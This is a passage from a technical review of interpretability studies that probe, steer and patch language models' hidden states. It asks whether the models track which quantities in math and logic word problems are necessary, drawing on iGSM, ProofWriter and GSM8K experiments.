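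Further edits do not easily distinguish the three models. If the tester replaces the digit with "some of them," all three answer 190. The first has no number to subtract, the second infers that the writer cannot expect a subtraction, and the third has nothing to put into the calculation by mistake. A warning in the prompt about irrelevant information might trigger different patterns in the first model, change the second model's guess, and make the third model's information about relevance strong enough to affect its answer. All three could improve by similar amounts.

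The written solution doesn't settle the matter either. o1-mini wrote that "we need to subtract" the small kiwis, but any of the three might write that. Like Claude's account of carrying the one, it also may not describe what the model did.

Edits to the text can still rule out explanations that predict different answers. The filler clauses without digits showed that a little extra text is harmless, and the necessary clauses in *GSM-Symbolic* showed that added difficulty is not enough to explain the NoOp errors. But an edit changes the input to every later stage of the computation, so it cannot show at which stage the error arose. To tell the three models apart, researchers would have to check whether the hidden states contain the information that the five is unnecessary while the model writes "88 − 5", and alter those states to see whether the subtraction disappears. Researchers have tried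 to do this for NoOp clauses in a model with 70 billion parameters.

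## Reading necessary quantities from a small model trained on generated problems

Experimenters can more easily look for necessary quantities in a model's hidden states when they know everything the model was trained on. Ye and colleagues wrote a program that generates word problems, trained a small model only on those problems, and probed its hidden states. Before the model writes the first word of its solution, the probes can recover which quantities are necessary with high accuracy. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model has identified every necessary quantity by that point, but the evidence supports a weaker conclusion.

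### How the problems are generated

Ye and colleagues call their collection iGSM because it imitates GSM8K and the program can produce infinitely many problems. The program starts from a fixed hierarchy, such as schools, classrooms, backpacks and stationery, with about 100 items at each level. For each problem, it picks a few items and links some of them across neighboring levels. Each link stands for a number given in the problem, such as how many school daypacks there are in each dance studio. The hierarchy also implies totals that are not given in the problem. To find the number of backpacks in a school, the solver multiplies the number of classrooms of each kind by the number of backpacks in each and adds the results.

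The program then draws the dependency graph, starting with the necessary part, so that every quantity in that part leads to the answer and the solution takes an exact number of arithmetic operations. Next, it adds unneeded quantities, some of which depend on necessary ones. Finally, it writes one sentence for each stated quantity, shuffles the sentences and puts the question at the end. A second version of the collection puts the question at the beginning.

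The problems are written in stilted English, with sentences like "The number of each Film Studio's Messenger Backpack equals 13". In the easiest printed example, each dance studio has 17 school daypacks, each film studio has 13 messenger backpacks, and the number of film studios in Central High is the sum of those two numbers. The question asks for the number of backpacks in Central High, which takes three more steps to find. The problem also defines how many film studios and dance studios Riverview High has, but the answer depends on neither.

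For training, the program gives each problem a solution that computes only the necessary quantities, one by one. The solution to the example gives Central High 17 + 13 = 7 film studios. The sum is 7 because all arithmetic is modulo 23, so numbers wrap around after 22, like hours on a clock. Ye and colleagues wanted to separate arithmetic mistakes from errors of reasoning. In ordinary arithmetic, a chain of twenty additions and multiplications can produce enormous numbers, and a model might fail only because it multiplied them wrongly. Even a small model can memorize the multiplication table for 23 numbers.

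Both models have GPT-2's design, with 12 layers and about 124 million parameters, and were trained from random weights so that they could not have already seen the test problems. GSM8K is too small to train a model this way. One model was trained on problems with up to 15 operations and the other on problems with up to 21. No solution structure in the test problems occurred in the training data. Since there are at least 90 trillion possible structures with 21 operations, the model could have memorized only a tiny fraction of them.

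Davis (2024), in *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models*, objects that the collection is far more uniform than any standard collection of word problems. Every sentence has the same form, and the problems amount to equations modulo 23 written as stories. In this arithmetic, if seven children have 20 cookies each, they have 2 cookies altogether. These are good reasons to doubt that the results apply to ordinary word problems, but they don't suggest that the model memorized its solutions.

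### Longer problems and unneeded steps

The model trained on up to 15 operations also solved longer problems. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) retrained it with the same recipe in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* and got clearly lower scores. The table gives the percentage of problems for which the answer and every solution step were correct.

| Operations | Ye and colleagues | Puduppully and colleagues |
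|---|---|---|
| 15 | 99.1 | 98.3 |
| 20 | 91.8 | 77.0 |
| 21 | 87.9 | 68.1 |
| 22 | 84.0 | 53.2 |
| 23 | 76.8 | 39.7 |

Training for twice as long raised the last figure only to 41.3%. Chance differences between training runs may explain part of the gap, since two runs of the same recipe differed by about ten points in answer accuracy on 23-operation problems. Both sets of results show that the model can handle longer solutions than it saw in training, but perhaps less reliably than the original paper suggests.

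Checking only the final answers would have overstated how well the model reasoned. On 23-operation problems, the retrained model gave the correct answer 58.0% of the time, but 31.6% of those correct answers came with a faulty solution. In about half of the faulty solutions, the model used the wrong quantity in a step that otherwise looked fine. The answer was usually still correct because the wrong quantity had the same value as the right one, or because a later multiplication by zero cancelled the error. Zeros are so common in iGSM that a program that always answered 0 would be right about 15% of the time.

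Ye and colleagues found at most 0.01 unneeded quantities per correct solution from the model, and they infer that it plans before it writes. Davis, who rejects most of the paper's claims, accepts the finding about short solutions. But the generated problems contain few quantities that the model could leave out. Puduppully and colleagues counted an average of 2.7 unneeded stated quantities in problems with 15 operations and 1.4 in problems with 23, and 60% of the 23-operation problems had none.

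Asking for a different quantity without changing the rest of the problem makes a harder test, because quantities that led to the original answer can become distractors. On such re-asked problems, the average number of unneeded quantities per correct solution rose to 0.12 for problems that originally had 23 operations, and to 0.44 for the second model on problems that originally had 32. Puduppully and colleagues found that 89% to 97% of the unneeded quantities in their model's solutions would have been needed to answer the original question, compared with only 18% to 28% of all the unneeded quantities available. The model had never seen the original question, so it seems to have partly inferred from the text what a question would normally ask.

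Puduppully and colleagues conclude that the solutions are short because of how the generator poses its questions. They argue that nothing else in a training problem ever depends on the quantity asked for, so the model can simply compute toward the end of the chain. This is true of the necessary quantities, but an unneeded quantity can depend on the one asked for, as the number of dance studios in Riverview High does in the Central High example. Their own results also show that the model takes the question into account. They generated and re-asked problems so that each had more irrelevant sentences, between 6 and 15, and about 90% of the model's correct solutions still had no unneeded step.

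Another model, trained on solutions that compute every quantity in the problem, computed nearly every quantity in its own solutions. Models therefore learn to leave quantities out from their training solutions. But to imitate solutions that compute only the necessary quantities, a model needs some way to tell which ones to leave out, and the probes were meant to find it.

### The six properties

Ye and colleagues probed for six properties of the quantities in a problem. The tiny problem they use to explain unneeded steps also shows how the properties differ. In it, X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X, and Y = X + 2, and the question asks for Y. The shortest solution computes X = 5 and then Y = 7, without computing E. The table shows five of the properties when the model has written only "X = 5".

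| Property | Meaning | X | E | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nece(A) | The answer requires A | yes | no | yes |
| known(A) | The solution has already computed A | yes | no | no |
| value(A) | The value of A, if the solution has computed it | 5 | none yet | none yet |
| can_next(A) | The next sentence could compute A | already computed | yes | yes |
| nece_next(A) | The next sentence could compute A, and the answer requires it | already computed | no | yes |

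At this point, E is ready but not needed. A model that tracked only which quantities are ready would be equally likely to write E or Y next.

The sixth property, dep(A, B), concerns pairs. It is true if A depends on B, directly or through other quantities. Here dep(E, X) and dep(Y, X) are true and dep(Y, E) is false. If $Q$ is the quantity the question asks for, then for every other quantity $A$,

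$$\text{nece}(A) = \text{dep}(Q, A).$$

A model that had worked out all the dependencies could therefore find the necessary quantities by looking up those that $Q$ depends on.

### V-probing

An ordinary linear probe has a fixed set of labels, but nece(A) has a different meaning for each quantity A, and A can be any of a huge number of phrases such as "Film Studio's Messenger Backpack". Ye and colleagues therefore put the name of the quantity into the model's input. They call the method V-probing, for "variable". To probe for nece(E) in the small problem, the experimenter takes the following steps:

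1. Cut the text off after the question, before the solution starts.
2. Append a start marker, the name of E and an end marker.
3. Run the model on this text with all its learned weights frozen, except for a small adjustment to the way it turns input tokens into lists of numbers.
4. Feed the last layer's hidden state at the end marker into a linear classifier that outputs "necessary" or "not necessary".

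The adjustment in the third step lets the model cope with markers it has never seen. If $W_E$ is the table that holds 768 numbers for every token, the probe replaces it with

$$\tilde{W}_E = W_E + UV,$$

where $U$ has only 8 columns and $V$ only 8 rows. This makes it a *rank-8* update, which can shift the tokens' numbers along only eight directions in the 768-dimensional space. Training fits $U$, $V$ and the classifier on many problems with known labels. The position of the cut depends on the property. For dep, it comes before the question if the question is last. For known, value, can_next and nece_next, it comes before the solution or after one of its sentences.

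Ye and colleagues trained each probe on the smaller problems for 100,000 steps, as many as they used to train the model, so the untrained-model baseline is especially important. They report that the probes on the trained model did much better than those on the untrained one, and better than always guessing the most common label, except on the hardest problems.

### How well the probe recovers necessary quantities

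These are the accuracies for nece, in percent. For re-asked problems, the number of operations is that of the original problem.

| Problems | Question last | Question first |
|---|---|---|
| 15 operations | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| 23 operations | 94.7 | 99.2 |
| 15 operations, re-asked | 93.4 | 98.5 |
| 23 operations, re-asked | 95.9 | 98.2 |
| 21 operations (second model) | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| 32 operations (second model) | 95.5 | 99.3 |
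| 21 operations, re-asked (second model) | 89.6 | 96.6 |
| 32 operations, re-asked (second model) | 92.0 | 97.2 |

The longest original problems state so few unneeded quantities that a rule calling every quantity necessary would also be right most of the time, so the probe's accuracy on them is limited evidence. The re-asked problems have many more unneeded quantities, and the probe still gets at least nine in ten right. They therefore provide the best evidence that information about which quantities are necessary can be read from the model.

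Accuracy is higher when the question comes first, because the model can use it while processing each sentence of the problem. When the question comes last, the model has only the few tokens after the story in which to find the necessary quantities.

Ye and colleagues also probed a 20-layer model at each layer. The probe could identify necessary quantities close to the asked one in the graph from early layers, but more distant ones only from later layers. This is consistent with the model starting at the question and tracing the arrows backwards through successive layers. Networks with few layers also did badly on long problems. A 4-layer model solved 27.3% of the 32-operation problems with the question last, while a 20-layer model with about half as many parameters solved 87.4%. Depth could help for other reasons, so this result supports the tracing account only indirectly.

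### Dependencies before the question

When the question comes last, Ye and colleagues probe for dep before the question appears. In the small problem, they would check whether E depends on X while the question could still be about any quantity. Because always answering "no" would be right for 83% of pairs, they report accuracy separately for pairs with a dependency and pairs without one. When A turns out to be unneeded, accuracy was between 98.5% and 99.7% for both kinds of pair.

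This surprised Ye and colleagues, who call it possibly the first evidence that a language model learns skills beyond those needed to fit its training data. The training solutions contain only necessary steps, so a model has to identify the necessary quantities to reproduce them. But no training solution computes E when the question is about Y, so training doesn't seem to reward the model for working out what E depends on.

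Davis replies that the model learned to predict the next token, not to solve problems, and that dependencies probably help with prediction. Two good reasons support this. First, when the question comes last, the earlier text doesn't show which quantities will be unneeded, so it is useful to work out the dependencies of E in case the question is about E. Second, dependencies help predict the text of the problem itself. If E depends on X, for example, no later sentence can define X in terms of E. The second reason also applies when the question comes first, and the probe was nearly as accurate in that case (97.8% or better). The finding is therefore weak evidence that the model learned a skill that training did not reward.

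### When the probe and the solution go wrong together

If the model writes an unneeded step because it has wrongly marked a quantity as necessary, the probe should also classify that quantity as necessary. Ye and colleagues checked this on re-asked problems by collecting the unneeded quantities in otherwise correct solutions. With the question last, the probe classified 60% of the first model's 2,180 unneeded quantities as necessary, and 79% of the second model's 8,431. These error rates are far higher than the probe's 4% to 10% across all quantities in re-asked problems.

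When the model answered wrongly, the researchers probed it just before its first incorrect step. In the cases they examined, the model had moved on to a quantity that it could not yet compute or that the answer did not require. With the question last, the probe for nece_next wrongly classified about 55% of these quantities as ready and necessary. The probe for can_next wrongly classified about 34% as ready. Across all quantities, both probes were wrong less than 2% of the time.

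Ye and colleagues conclude that many of the model's mistakes come from errors in its internal planning, and that probing can detect some of them before the model writes anything. The second claim is well supported for unneeded steps, because the nece probe runs before the solution starts. But Davis is right that detecting some mistakes earlier doesn't explain why the model makes them.

The link between the probe's errors and the model's may also be less informative than it seems. The training solutions include a sentence for each necessary quantity and none for the others, so "the answer requires A" and "the solution will compute A" are the same label. A probe that had learned to detect what the model is about to write would score just as well on normal problems and would share the model's errors. The two labels differ in the unneeded steps of re-asked problems, where the probe mostly agreed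 with what the model wrote. The hidden states may therefore contain a list of the quantities the model is likely to write about, rather than those the answer requires.

The difference would matter for a problem like the one with the small kiwis. A probe of this kind might classify the five as necessary because the model was about to subtract it, regardless of what other information the model had about whether small kiwis count.

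The model that learned to compute everything could help separate the two labels. It still answered 75.3% of 20-operation problems correctly, but it computes quantities whether or not they are necessary. If a probe could pick out the necessary quantities in that model too, it would be reading something other than the model's next steps. Puduppully and colleagues examined only the model's written solutions and answers.

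### Does the model plan before it writes?

The short solutions don't prove that the model plans ahead, because it could identify necessary quantities as it goes along. Davis argues that they do, since a system could not reliably produce them without first working out the whole solution. But to write a solution without unneeded steps, the model only has to choose one quantity at a time that is both ready and necessary. After writing "X = 5", it has to choose Y over E, but it didn't need to have ruled out E before it started.

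The probe for nece was meant to settle this, because it runs before the solution begins. But V-probing appends the name of a quantity and lets all the layers process that name, with attention to the whole problem, instead of reading the hidden states the model had when it finished the question. The model might work out whether E is necessary only when it processes the name. The rank-8 update also changes the numbers for the problem's tokens, so the hidden states are not quite those of the model's normal run.

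A model can do a fair amount of this work in a single pass through the network. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model to give the answer without a written solution, and it solved 98% of problems with five operations and 25% of those with fifteen.

The same objection applies to the dependencies. Asking whether E depends on X is the same as asking whether X would be necessary if the question were about E. A model that can find the necessary quantities for any question could use the same method when the probe names E and X. High accuracy on dep therefore doesn't show that the model had computed every dependency before the question. The untrained baseline can't rule out this explanation, because a network with random weights has no such method.

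So the probes show that the trained weights, with a small adjustment to the input, can produce the information before the model has written anything. They don't show whether the model normally does this, or whether its solution relies on the result. Neither Ye and colleagues nor Puduppully and colleagues altered hidden states to find out. The second paper by Ye and colleagues on these problems instead studies whether including corrected mistakes in the training data helps.

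Patching could provide the missing evidence. An experimenter could copy hidden states from the end of a question about E into a run that asks for Y. If this made the model write E after X, those states would carry information that determines which quantities the model chooses. Testing whether the model has a complete plan would require changing whether one distant quantity counts as necessary and checking whether only the steps that involve it change.

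### Models trained on ordinary text

Even if the small model does plan, a model trained on ordinary text may not. Davis points out that a network trained on a few hundred words and half a dozen sentence patterns is hardly a language model, so its abilities show at most what a large language model might be able to do. The tasks also differ, because a solver that knows which items belong to which category can find every distractor in iGSM by tracing formulas, while in the kiwi problem it has to know that a small kiwi is still a kiwi.

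Ye and colleagues offer some evidence of a connection between the small model and larger ones. In 2024, they gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o simplified iGSM problems with five worked examples. GPT-4o was close to guessing on problems with 11 or more operations. Like the small model, both models computed unneeded quantities or tried to compute quantities that could not yet be computed. But these are natural ways to fail at such problems, and similar errors in the text don't imply similar hidden states.

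Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as State Transition*, applied V-probing to Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, which were trained on ordinary text, but probed for the correct answer instead of the necessary quantities. On competition math problems, the probe on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model correctly classified proposed answers as right or wrong 64.9% of the time before the model had written anything. Guessing would score 50%, and the same probe on an untrained network scored 53.7%. Further training raised the probe's accuracy by at most 11 points, but raised the accuracy of the written answers by up to 49 points.

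The probe's success in finding the correct answer before the model began writing was also only weakly related to whether the model's written answer was correct. The relationship was much stronger at the end of the written reasoning, which suggests that these models do much of the computation as they write. A model could still identify the necessary quantities in advance and compute their values later, which the experiment didn't test.

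Zhang and colleagues' results also show why every V-probe needs its own untrained baseline. On the easiest multiple-choice version of one logic task, the probe on the untrained network scored 57%, compared with 25% for guessing. The probe on the trained model scored 100%. The model clearly contributed to that score, but part of it may have come from the probe itself.

A probe can suggest planning that an intervention fails to confirm, as in an experiment on ordinary text in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). Probes on the last token of a prompt had some success at predicting which animal the model would mention in its next sentence, especially in two larger Qwen3 models. The experimenters then replaced the last token's activations with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. This did not have the causal effect on the choice of animal they required as evidence of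 planning, so they concluded that the models were probably not planning the animal in advance.

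## Recovering the dependency graph from hidden states

The probes for nece and dep were built for a small model trained only on generated problems. Zhong and colleagues tried, with partial success, to rebuild a problem's whole dependency graph from the hidden states of models trained on ordinary text, mainly the Qwen3 family. They also altered the hidden states, a step missing from the work on generated problems. But every node in their graphs is necessary, so the experiments test whether a model holds information about how the necessary quantities depend on one another, not whether it can separate them from distractors.

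Most of the experiments use logic problems from ProofWriter. Each problem has a *theory*, made up of facts and rules, and a *query*, a statement the solver must judge true or false. In the paper's example, Fiona is cold. Under the rules, cold people are green, green people are young, people who are both green and young are smart, smart people are red, and people who are both green and red are nice. The query is "Fiona is nice". ProofWriter supplies a proof for each answer, and Zhong and colleagues turn every fact and conclusion in that proof into a node. Each rule becomes one or more arrows from its conditions to its conclusion.

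### Depth, distance and adjacency

The pen problem shows how the three measured properties work. Suppose the question is how many pens are left altogether. The 14 red pens (a) and the 6 blue pens (b) give 20 pens in stock (c), and the stock and the 5 pens sold (d) give the answer, 15. For each node $v$, Zhong and colleagues find the longest path along the arrows to the answer $s$ and then reverse the scale, so that the answer has the greatest depth:

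$$d_{\text{raw}}(v) = \max_{p \in P(v \to s)} |p|, \qquad d_v = \max_{u} d_{\text{raw}}(u) - d_{\text{raw}}(v).$$

Here $P(v \to s)$ is the set of paths from $v$ to the answer and $|p|$ is the number of arrows in a path.

| Node | Longest path to the answer | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| a: 14 red pens | 2 | 0 |
| b: 6 blue pens | 2 | 0 |
| c: 20 pens in stock | 1 | 1 |
| d: 5 pens sold | 1 | 1 |
| Answer: 15 pens left | 0 | 2 |

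Depth is counted back from the answer, so d has the same depth as c, even though the text states d outright and the solver must compute c.

The *distance* between two nodes is the length of the longest directed path between them, in either direction. It is 1 for a and c, and 2 for a and the answer. No path joins a and b, a and d, or c and d, so those pairs have no distance. *Adjacency* records whether an arrow joins two nodes directly, as it does for a and c, b and c, c and the answer, and d and the answer.

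The distance between two nodes is the length of the longest path between them, so it can be more than 1 even when an arrow joins them directly. For example, "Fiona is green" is one of the two conditions for "Fiona is nice", so an arrow joins them. The other condition, that Fiona is red, also depends on her being green, through her being young and smart. The longest path therefore has four arrows, which makes the distance 4.

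### From hidden states to a graph

To get a hidden state for a node, Zhong and colleagues give the model the full theory followed by the node's statement, for example "Fiona is green". They average the hidden states over that statement's tokens at one layer to get a single list of numbers, $z_v$. They repeat this for every node and layer, without changing the model's weights.

The depth probe is linear, with the prediction $\hat{d}_v = w^\top z_v$. Training uses pairs of nodes from the same graph in which $u$ is exactly one level deeper than $v$, and it minimizes

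$$L_{\text{depth}} = \log\left(1 + e^{-(\hat{d}_u - \hat{d}_v)}\right).$$

This loss is large when the probe puts the two nodes in the wrong order and close to zero when the order is clearly right. The distance probe works the same way on $|z_u - z_v|$, the absolute differences between two nodes' hidden states, and is trained to match the true distance. Both probes have *rank 1*, meaning that they use a single direction in the hidden states.

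The paper's first version, from January 2026, rebuilds the graph from these two predictions. It draws an arrow between two nodes if their predicted distance and the gap between their predicted depths are both below chosen thresholds, and points the arrow toward the deeper node. In the pen problem, this could easily draw a false arrow from the red pens to the pens sold, since their depths are 0 and 1. The distance probe is unlikely to prevent this, because pairs without a path give it no distance to train on. The later version adds an adjacency probe.

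Recovery improves quickly over the first layers, peaks in the middle of the network, and declines slightly toward the end. In Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers, it peaks at about layers 22 to 25. Shallow nodes are easiest to place from earlier layers and deep nodes from later ones, which would be expected if the model derived conclusions one after another from the facts. In one six-node problem, the graph rebuilt from layer 22 had the nodes almost perfectly in order and contained four of the six true arrows.

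Across all the test problems, the rebuilt graphs were less accurate. Zhong and colleagues score them with F1, which combines the share of drawn arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows that were drawn. In the January version, the best F1 was between 0.5 and 0.6. In the proof about Fiona, which has six nodes and seven arrows, someone who knew only the order of the nodes could score 0.64 by drawing an arrow between every pair, 15 in all, or 0.83 by joining each node only to the next. Other proofs branch more, so these figures are not a baseline for the whole collection, but they show that a method could reach an F1 of 0.5 to 0.6 using only the rough order of the statements.

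Zhong and colleagues found that F1 stayed near its best value over a wide range of thresholds, which they interpret as robustness. But with generous thresholds the procedure joins nearly every pair, so the stable score may partly reflect how well dense graphs do on short proofs. The evidence for order is therefore stronger than the evidence for individual arrows.

### Baselines and model size

In the January version, node ranks predicted from the best layer of Qwen3-14B had a correlation with the true ranks in a proof of above 0.75 for depth and about 0.6 for distance. None of the three baselines reached 0.4. The *node-only* baseline, which omits the theory, kept a weak signal, mainly for distance. Word counts gave results close to chance, and shuffled labels gave correlations close to zero.

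The probes are therefore detecting something that the model computes from the statement and the theory together, but it could be simpler than a graph. A fact such as "Fiona is cold" appears word for word in the theory, while the conclusions do not, and a model can easily detect a repeated sentence. In the proof about Fiona, a probe that could only tell the one fact from the five conclusions would reach a rank correlation of 0.65 for depth. The real probe did better and often picked out the final conclusion too, so repetition cannot explain everything. None of the three baselines can use this cue, so adding one that checks for repeated sentences would show how much of the result repetition explains.

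Recovery improved steadily with size across Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and improved most for distance. The type of training made less difference, as a 4-billion-parameter model trained only to predict text did nearly as well as versions of it trained to follow instructions or to reason at length. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the structure comes from the initial training on text and that later training mostly changes how the model writes its answers. Some of the improvement with size may occur because larger models tend to have longer hidden states, which give a linear probe more numbers to combine.

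### Correct and incorrect generations

In the experiments described so far, the model is given each step of the proof. Zhong and colleagues also probed models that were writing their own solutions. They stopped the output after various numbers of tokens and obtained the hidden states either by appending a node's statement to the unfinished solution or from the tokens where the model had written that statement itself.

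In Qwen3-14B, the rebuilt graphs were closer to the true ones in runs that ended in a correct answer than in runs that didn't, and the gap widened as the solutions grew longer. The quality of the graphs also depended on model size. Those recovered from the 0.6-billion-parameter model stayed poor throughout, while those from models with 4 billion parameters or more kept improving as the models wrote.

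This pattern fits the idea that a model builds up the graph as it reasons, but differences in the text could also produce it. A good solution states the facts, then the intermediate conclusions, then the result. When the probe reads the model's own statements, their position in the text therefore strongly predicts their depth, and it does so less well in a confused solution. Difficulty could also cause the pattern, because a long proof is harder both for the model to find and for the probes to reconstruct. Comparing correct and incorrect attempts at the same problem would control for difficulty, and predicting depth from the order of mention alone would show how much information about depth the position provides.

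### The graphs from GSM8K

Zhong and colleagues repeated the probing on GSM8K, which has no ready-made proofs. They had GPT-5 mini read each problem with its worked answer and write out the graph, with results stated in words instead of equations. In their example, Jayden will be half of Ernesto's age in 3 years, Ernesto is 11 now, and the question is how old Jayden is now. The nodes are the two given statements, followed by "In 3 years, Ernesto will be 14 years old", "In 3 years, Jayden will be 7 years old" and "Jayden is 4 years old now". The final node has depth 3. The experiment kept only graphs whose final node had a depth of at least 5, so it would have excluded this problem.

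Recovery again rose to a peak in the middle layers and then fell. It was generally better than on ProofWriter, but the node-only and word-count baselines were slightly better too. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the statements being easier to tell apart than ProofWriter's near-identical sentences about who is green and who is red. Shuffling the labels still removed almost all the signal.

The main finding carries over to arithmetic, although the model did not have to do the calculations when it was given the solution. A node such as "In 3 years, Ernesto will be 14 years old" already contains the result, so the model only has to register where it belongs in the solution. When models wrote their own solutions to GSM8K problems, the recovered graphs still tracked correctness, though less closely than on ProofWriter.

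### No distractors among the nodes

The definition of depth excludes distractors. If the question is how many pens are left, the price of 3 dollars has no path to the answer, so it has no depth for the probe to predict. The graphs also leave out distractors. The theory about Fiona contains 14 facts, but only "Fiona is cold" becomes a node, because the proof uses no other fact. For GSM8K, GPT-5 mini was instructed to include only statements "necessary for solving the problem" and to create no nodes for irrelevant information.

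The logic experiment doesn't require the model to know the question, because the probe's input is the theory and one statement, without the query. In the proof about Fiona, a node's depth is the number of steps it takes to derive it from the facts. If the query were "Fiona is smart" instead of "Fiona is nice", the first four nodes would keep their depths of 0 to 3. A model could represent all of this while treating every fact in the theory as equally relevant. By contrast, the pens sold have depth 1 only because of the question. Problems in which many facts enter late would test the model harder.

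*Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study, tested the two abilities separately. It also used ProofWriter, but kept the useless statements in. Its probe reads attention weights, which show how strongly the model draws on each statement when it answers. The probe first has to pick out the useful statements. It is then given the useful ones and has to put them in order. Each task is scored from 0 to 100, where 0 means the probe does no better than it does on an untrained network. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on problems that take one reasoning step, with four worked examples in the prompt.

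| Statements in the problem | Picking the useful ones | Ordering the useful ones | Answers correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44.8 | 93.3 | 95.1 |
| 12 | 26.2 | 77.6 | 90.5 |
| 24 | 9.4 | 80.3 | 86.1 |

With 24 statements, the order of the useful ones was still easy to read, but the probe could hardly distinguish them from the others. So a probe can succeed at ordering, which is what Zhong and colleagues measure, even when almost no information about relevance is readable.

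The probe's low scores for picking out useful statements don't show that LLaMA lacked information about which ones were useful. LLaMA answered 86% of the problems correctly. The probe also averages attention over all heads in a layer, which would hide a few heads that specialize in relevant statements. On a set of school science questions, the same probe picked out the useful statements almost perfectly (scores of 96 to 97), although LLaMA answered only a little over half of those questions correctly.

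Hou and colleagues also tested whether ordering and distraction are connected. They negated one useless statement in each ProofWriter problem, which leaves the correct answer unchanged. LLaMA's accuracy fell by about 10 points where the ordering score was below 70 and rose by about 4 where the score was high. At least in this model, distraction was weaker when the order was more readable.

### Steering toward the correct graph

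To find out whether the model uses the structure, Zhong and colleagues altered it while Qwen3-4B was solving ProofWriter problems. They let the model write 384 tokens and located the latest place where it had stated each node of the correct proof. They then calculated how to change the hidden states $H$ at those places, in layer 21, so that the depth, distance and adjacency probes would give predictions closer to the correct graph. If $L$ is the probes' combined error, the altered states are

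$$\tilde{H} = H - \epsilon\,\|H\|\,\frac{\nabla_H L}{\|\nabla_H L\|}.$$

The negative of the fraction gives the direction in which the error falls fastest, and $\epsilon$ limits the change to 0.001, or a tenth of a percent of the size of the hidden states. The model then reprocessed its text with the altered states and continued writing. In some runs, the researchers repeated the procedure after 1,024 and 2,048 tokens.

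They did this for 121 problems that the model had originally answered wrongly and 121 that it had answered correctly, with three continuations per problem, or 363 per group. The table gives the number of correct continuations.

| Steering after | Originally wrong | Originally correct |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 47 | 332 |
| 384 tokens | 63 | 331 |
| 384 and 1,024 tokens | 71 | 336 |
| 384, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens | 73 | 334 |

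The paper reports the rise from 47 to 73 correct continuations as a relative gain of 55%. That is a rise from 13% to 20% of all the originally wrong cases, so four out of five were still wrong after steering.

The full gain of 26 is unlikely to be due to chance. If the continuations are independent draws, the difference between two such counts has a standard deviation of at most about 10. The gain of 16 from a single intervention is less certain. Zhong and colleagues also chose their settings on separate problems, so they did not pick the best result after the fact.

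Steering also seems to do more than disturb the model. Each answer is either true or false, so flipping answers at random would correct some of the wrong ones. To produce 73 correct continuations in the first group, random flipping would have to change about one answer in ten, which would lower the second group's count from 332 to about 303. With steering, that count was 334. This doesn't rule out disturbance, because a model may be less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, which would make the wrong ones easier to flip.

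The usual way to close this gap is to repeat the experiment with vectors of the same size that point in other directions. Zhong and colleagues describe their method in Appendix K but mention neither random directions nor directions toward a shuffled graph. Other steering studies include such controls. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) compares each steering vector with up to 20 random ones of equal magnitude. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four models toward or away from behaviors such as flattery and refusal. The learned directions moved the models' choices by an average of 0.124 on a scale from 0 to 1, while random directions and directions built from shuffled labels had almost no effect.

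Random vectors can sometimes change a model's answers, though. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) rescued failed solutions by copying in hidden states. When random vectors of the same size replaced the copied states, 20.7% of the successful rescues still worked. That figure can't be applied to the ProofWriter results, because replacing a whole hidden state is a much larger change than adding a vector a thousandth of its size. A random vector that small might well have no effect, but this is unknown without the control.

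### What the steering supplied

A random vector would still not address the more serious problem, which is that the researchers calculated the steering direction for each problem from its correct proof. They altered only statements that belong to the proof, and pushed each one toward its correct place in it. Suppose the model has written a dozen conclusions about Fiona and Gary and is stuck. Steering picks out the few that matter and puts them in order. If the model then finishes the problem, the steering helped, but the model need not have known beforehand which conclusions mattered.

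The result therefore supports only the claim that the hidden states at these statements affect the answer, and that moving them in directions tied to the correct proof improves it. It does not establish whether the model uses its own version of the graph when it solves problems without steering. It also leaves open why steering helps, which may be because it imposes an order or because it marks what is relevant.

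Pushing the same statements toward a shuffled graph would help to separate the effect of order from that of relevance. If the shuffled graph corrected as many solutions as the true one, the benefit would come from picking out the right statements rather than ordering them. The experimenter would have to check that the shuffled directions differ enough from the true one. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) made control directions for a Qwen3 model by randomly flipping signs in the procedure that had produced the real direction. A quarter of these controls still had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real direction. Ordinary random directions have the opposite problem, because almost all of them are nearly perpendicular to the real one, which makes the comparison too easy.

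A stronger test of the causal claim would be to steer the model toward a different graph and predict how its output will change. *What if This Modified That?* (2021) had already used gradients through a trained probe to alter a model's internal states so that they fit a different sentence structure, and examined how its predictions changed. On ProofWriter, the simplest version would reverse the sign of the steering vector in runs the model originally got right. If the model relies on the graph, pushing its hidden states away from the correct graph should make it fail more often than a random push of the same size. Zhong and colleagues steered these runs only toward the correct graph, which left little room for improvement because the model was already getting them right.

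## Tracing the choice of operation and operands through the layers

Patching is easier to interpret than steering toward a correct proof, because the experimenter decides how the two runs differ. Two studies used patching on short problems that a model has to answer without written reasoning. They located the layers at which the operation, the numbers and the result reach the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer. They show much less about whether the model would ignore an irrelevant number, because most of their problems don't contain one.

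### Following the numbers to the last token

*A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, 2023) applies mediation analysis to questions such as "What is the sum of 25 and 7?", which isolate the arithmetic because they have no story to interpret. Stolfo also worked on the 2022 framework, which was based on edits to the text. In the 2023 paper, the mediators are parts of the network, namely the output of each attention step and each MLP at each token.

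The experimenters start with two questions that differ only in their numbers, say the sum of 25 and 7 (the source) and the sum of 40 and 9 (the target). They patch the output of one component, such as the layer-19 MLP at the last token, from the source run into the target run and record how the probabilities of the two answers, 32 and 49, change.

Let $r$ be the source's result and $r'$ the target's. If $P$ gives the model's probabilities on the unaltered target and $P^*_z$ those after patching component $z$, the indirect effect of $z$ is

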